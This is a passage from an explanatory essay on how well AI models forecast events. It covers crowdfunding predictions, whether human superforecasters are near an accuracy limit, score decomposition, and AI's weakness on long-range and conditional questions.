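The gap between the best model and the best investor just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063). It is probably also inflated by luck, because the best model was picked from 19 and the best investor from only three. The models' accuracy rankings on a second set of 26 projects correlated at about 0.54 with their rankings on the first set, so the differences between models were partly real.

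The managers also did better than their correlation suggests. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the actual top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's choices. They mostly misordered the weak projects, which matters little to someone deciding where to invest.

More capable models did not always forecast more accurately. Claude models ranked near the bottom despite high scores on most benchmarks, and the smallest Gemma model beat the largest. Csaszar and colleagues compared accuracy with scores on three benchmarks and found a significant correlation only with Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions. Their figures imply a correlation of about 0.57, against 0.30 for a coding test and 0.20 for a test of broad knowledge. They conclude that foresight depends more on reasoning than on recalling facts. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion,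 because Humanity's Last Exam also requires a great deal of specialist knowledge, and 19 models from a few companies aren't enough to separate the effects of reasoning and recall.

The outcomes were also known within weeks and measured how much money people pledged. A model that can predict which gadgets will appeal to buyers may be unable to predict whether anyone can build them.

### How close people are to the limit

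In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They think that much of the error in forecasting is irreducible because the events involve chance, and that skilled people are already close to the limit of accuracy, which would leave more capable AI little room to do better.

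A formula shows why this is hard to check. Say that the best possible use of the available information would give an event a probability of p, and a forecaster says q. On ForecastBench's scale, the expected score is:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the irreducible error and the second is the avoidable error. If the best possible forecast is 80%, someone who says 70% can expect a score of 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17. Being ten percentage points off makes the expected score only about 6% worse, so forecasters with similar scores may differ in ways that matter to a decision-maker. The superforecasters' 0.081 could be almost entirely irreducible error or largely avoidable error, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

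An AI that forecasts better than the superforecasters could settle whether their error is avoidable. If an AI scored 0.060 on the same questions, over a large enough set to rule out luck, at least a quarter of the superforecasters' error must have been avoidable. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* predicts an answer within a year or two. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI will level off at or slightly above the best human scores instead of improving well past them. Matching those scores would not show whether they are right, because AI would reach that level in either case.

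Daniel Reeves, who thinks forecasting accuracy is close to a limit, cites a 2010 study he co-wrote in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% to 6% on sports results and box office revenue. However, the markets and the models could both have been missing the same information, and there is far more past data on sports and films than on most new technologies.

Today's best forecasters may also fall short of what is possible. The Hindustan Times cites research by Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Someone who had studied only the ordinary forecasters might have concluded that nobody could forecast any further ahead.

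If the accuracy of AI forecasts levels off, that could be because AI systems rely on the same news as people. The limit on accuracy depends on the information available, so new information can raise it. For example, the start-up Mantic gives its system datasets that ordinary AI models can't easily reach.

Stories of trading profits are weak evidence against the limit. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, but this was the sixth-best return in the site's history, so luck probably helped. A trader can also beat market prices without forecasting better than a team of superforecasters.

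### Forecasts beyond a few months

Nearly all the evidence that AI has caught up comes from questions that resolved within months. Karger and colleagues compared AI with superforecasters only on forecasts made 7 to 180 days ahead, and the Metaculus Cup lasts about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years. Nobody has been able to test this properly, because good AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough.

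Long-range technology forecasts often require several things to go right. An electric car that charges in five minutes needs a working battery, a factory that can make it and chargers that are powerful enough. In 2024, models were especially poor at questions about combinations of events. Karger and colleagues found that the best model scored 0.130 on a set that included such questions, compared with 0.076 for superforecasters (lower is better), even though the researchers calculated the human score by assuming that the events were independent.

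A later test by the Forecasting Research Institute found that models were also much worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. Astral Codex Ten reports that experts at the institute expected this to improve gradually but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

AI systems also have trouble forecasting AI progress, as people do. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) that year. Astral Codex Ten counts this among their underestimates of AI progress. Because both err in the same direction here, averaging their forecasts wouldn't remove the error.

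Researchers could test long-range forecasting without waiting years for the results if they had a capable model trained only on text from before 2015. They could ask it to forecast the technology of 2020 and compare its answers with what happened, provided that no later text had slipped into its training data. Telling a current model to ignore later information doesn't work well.
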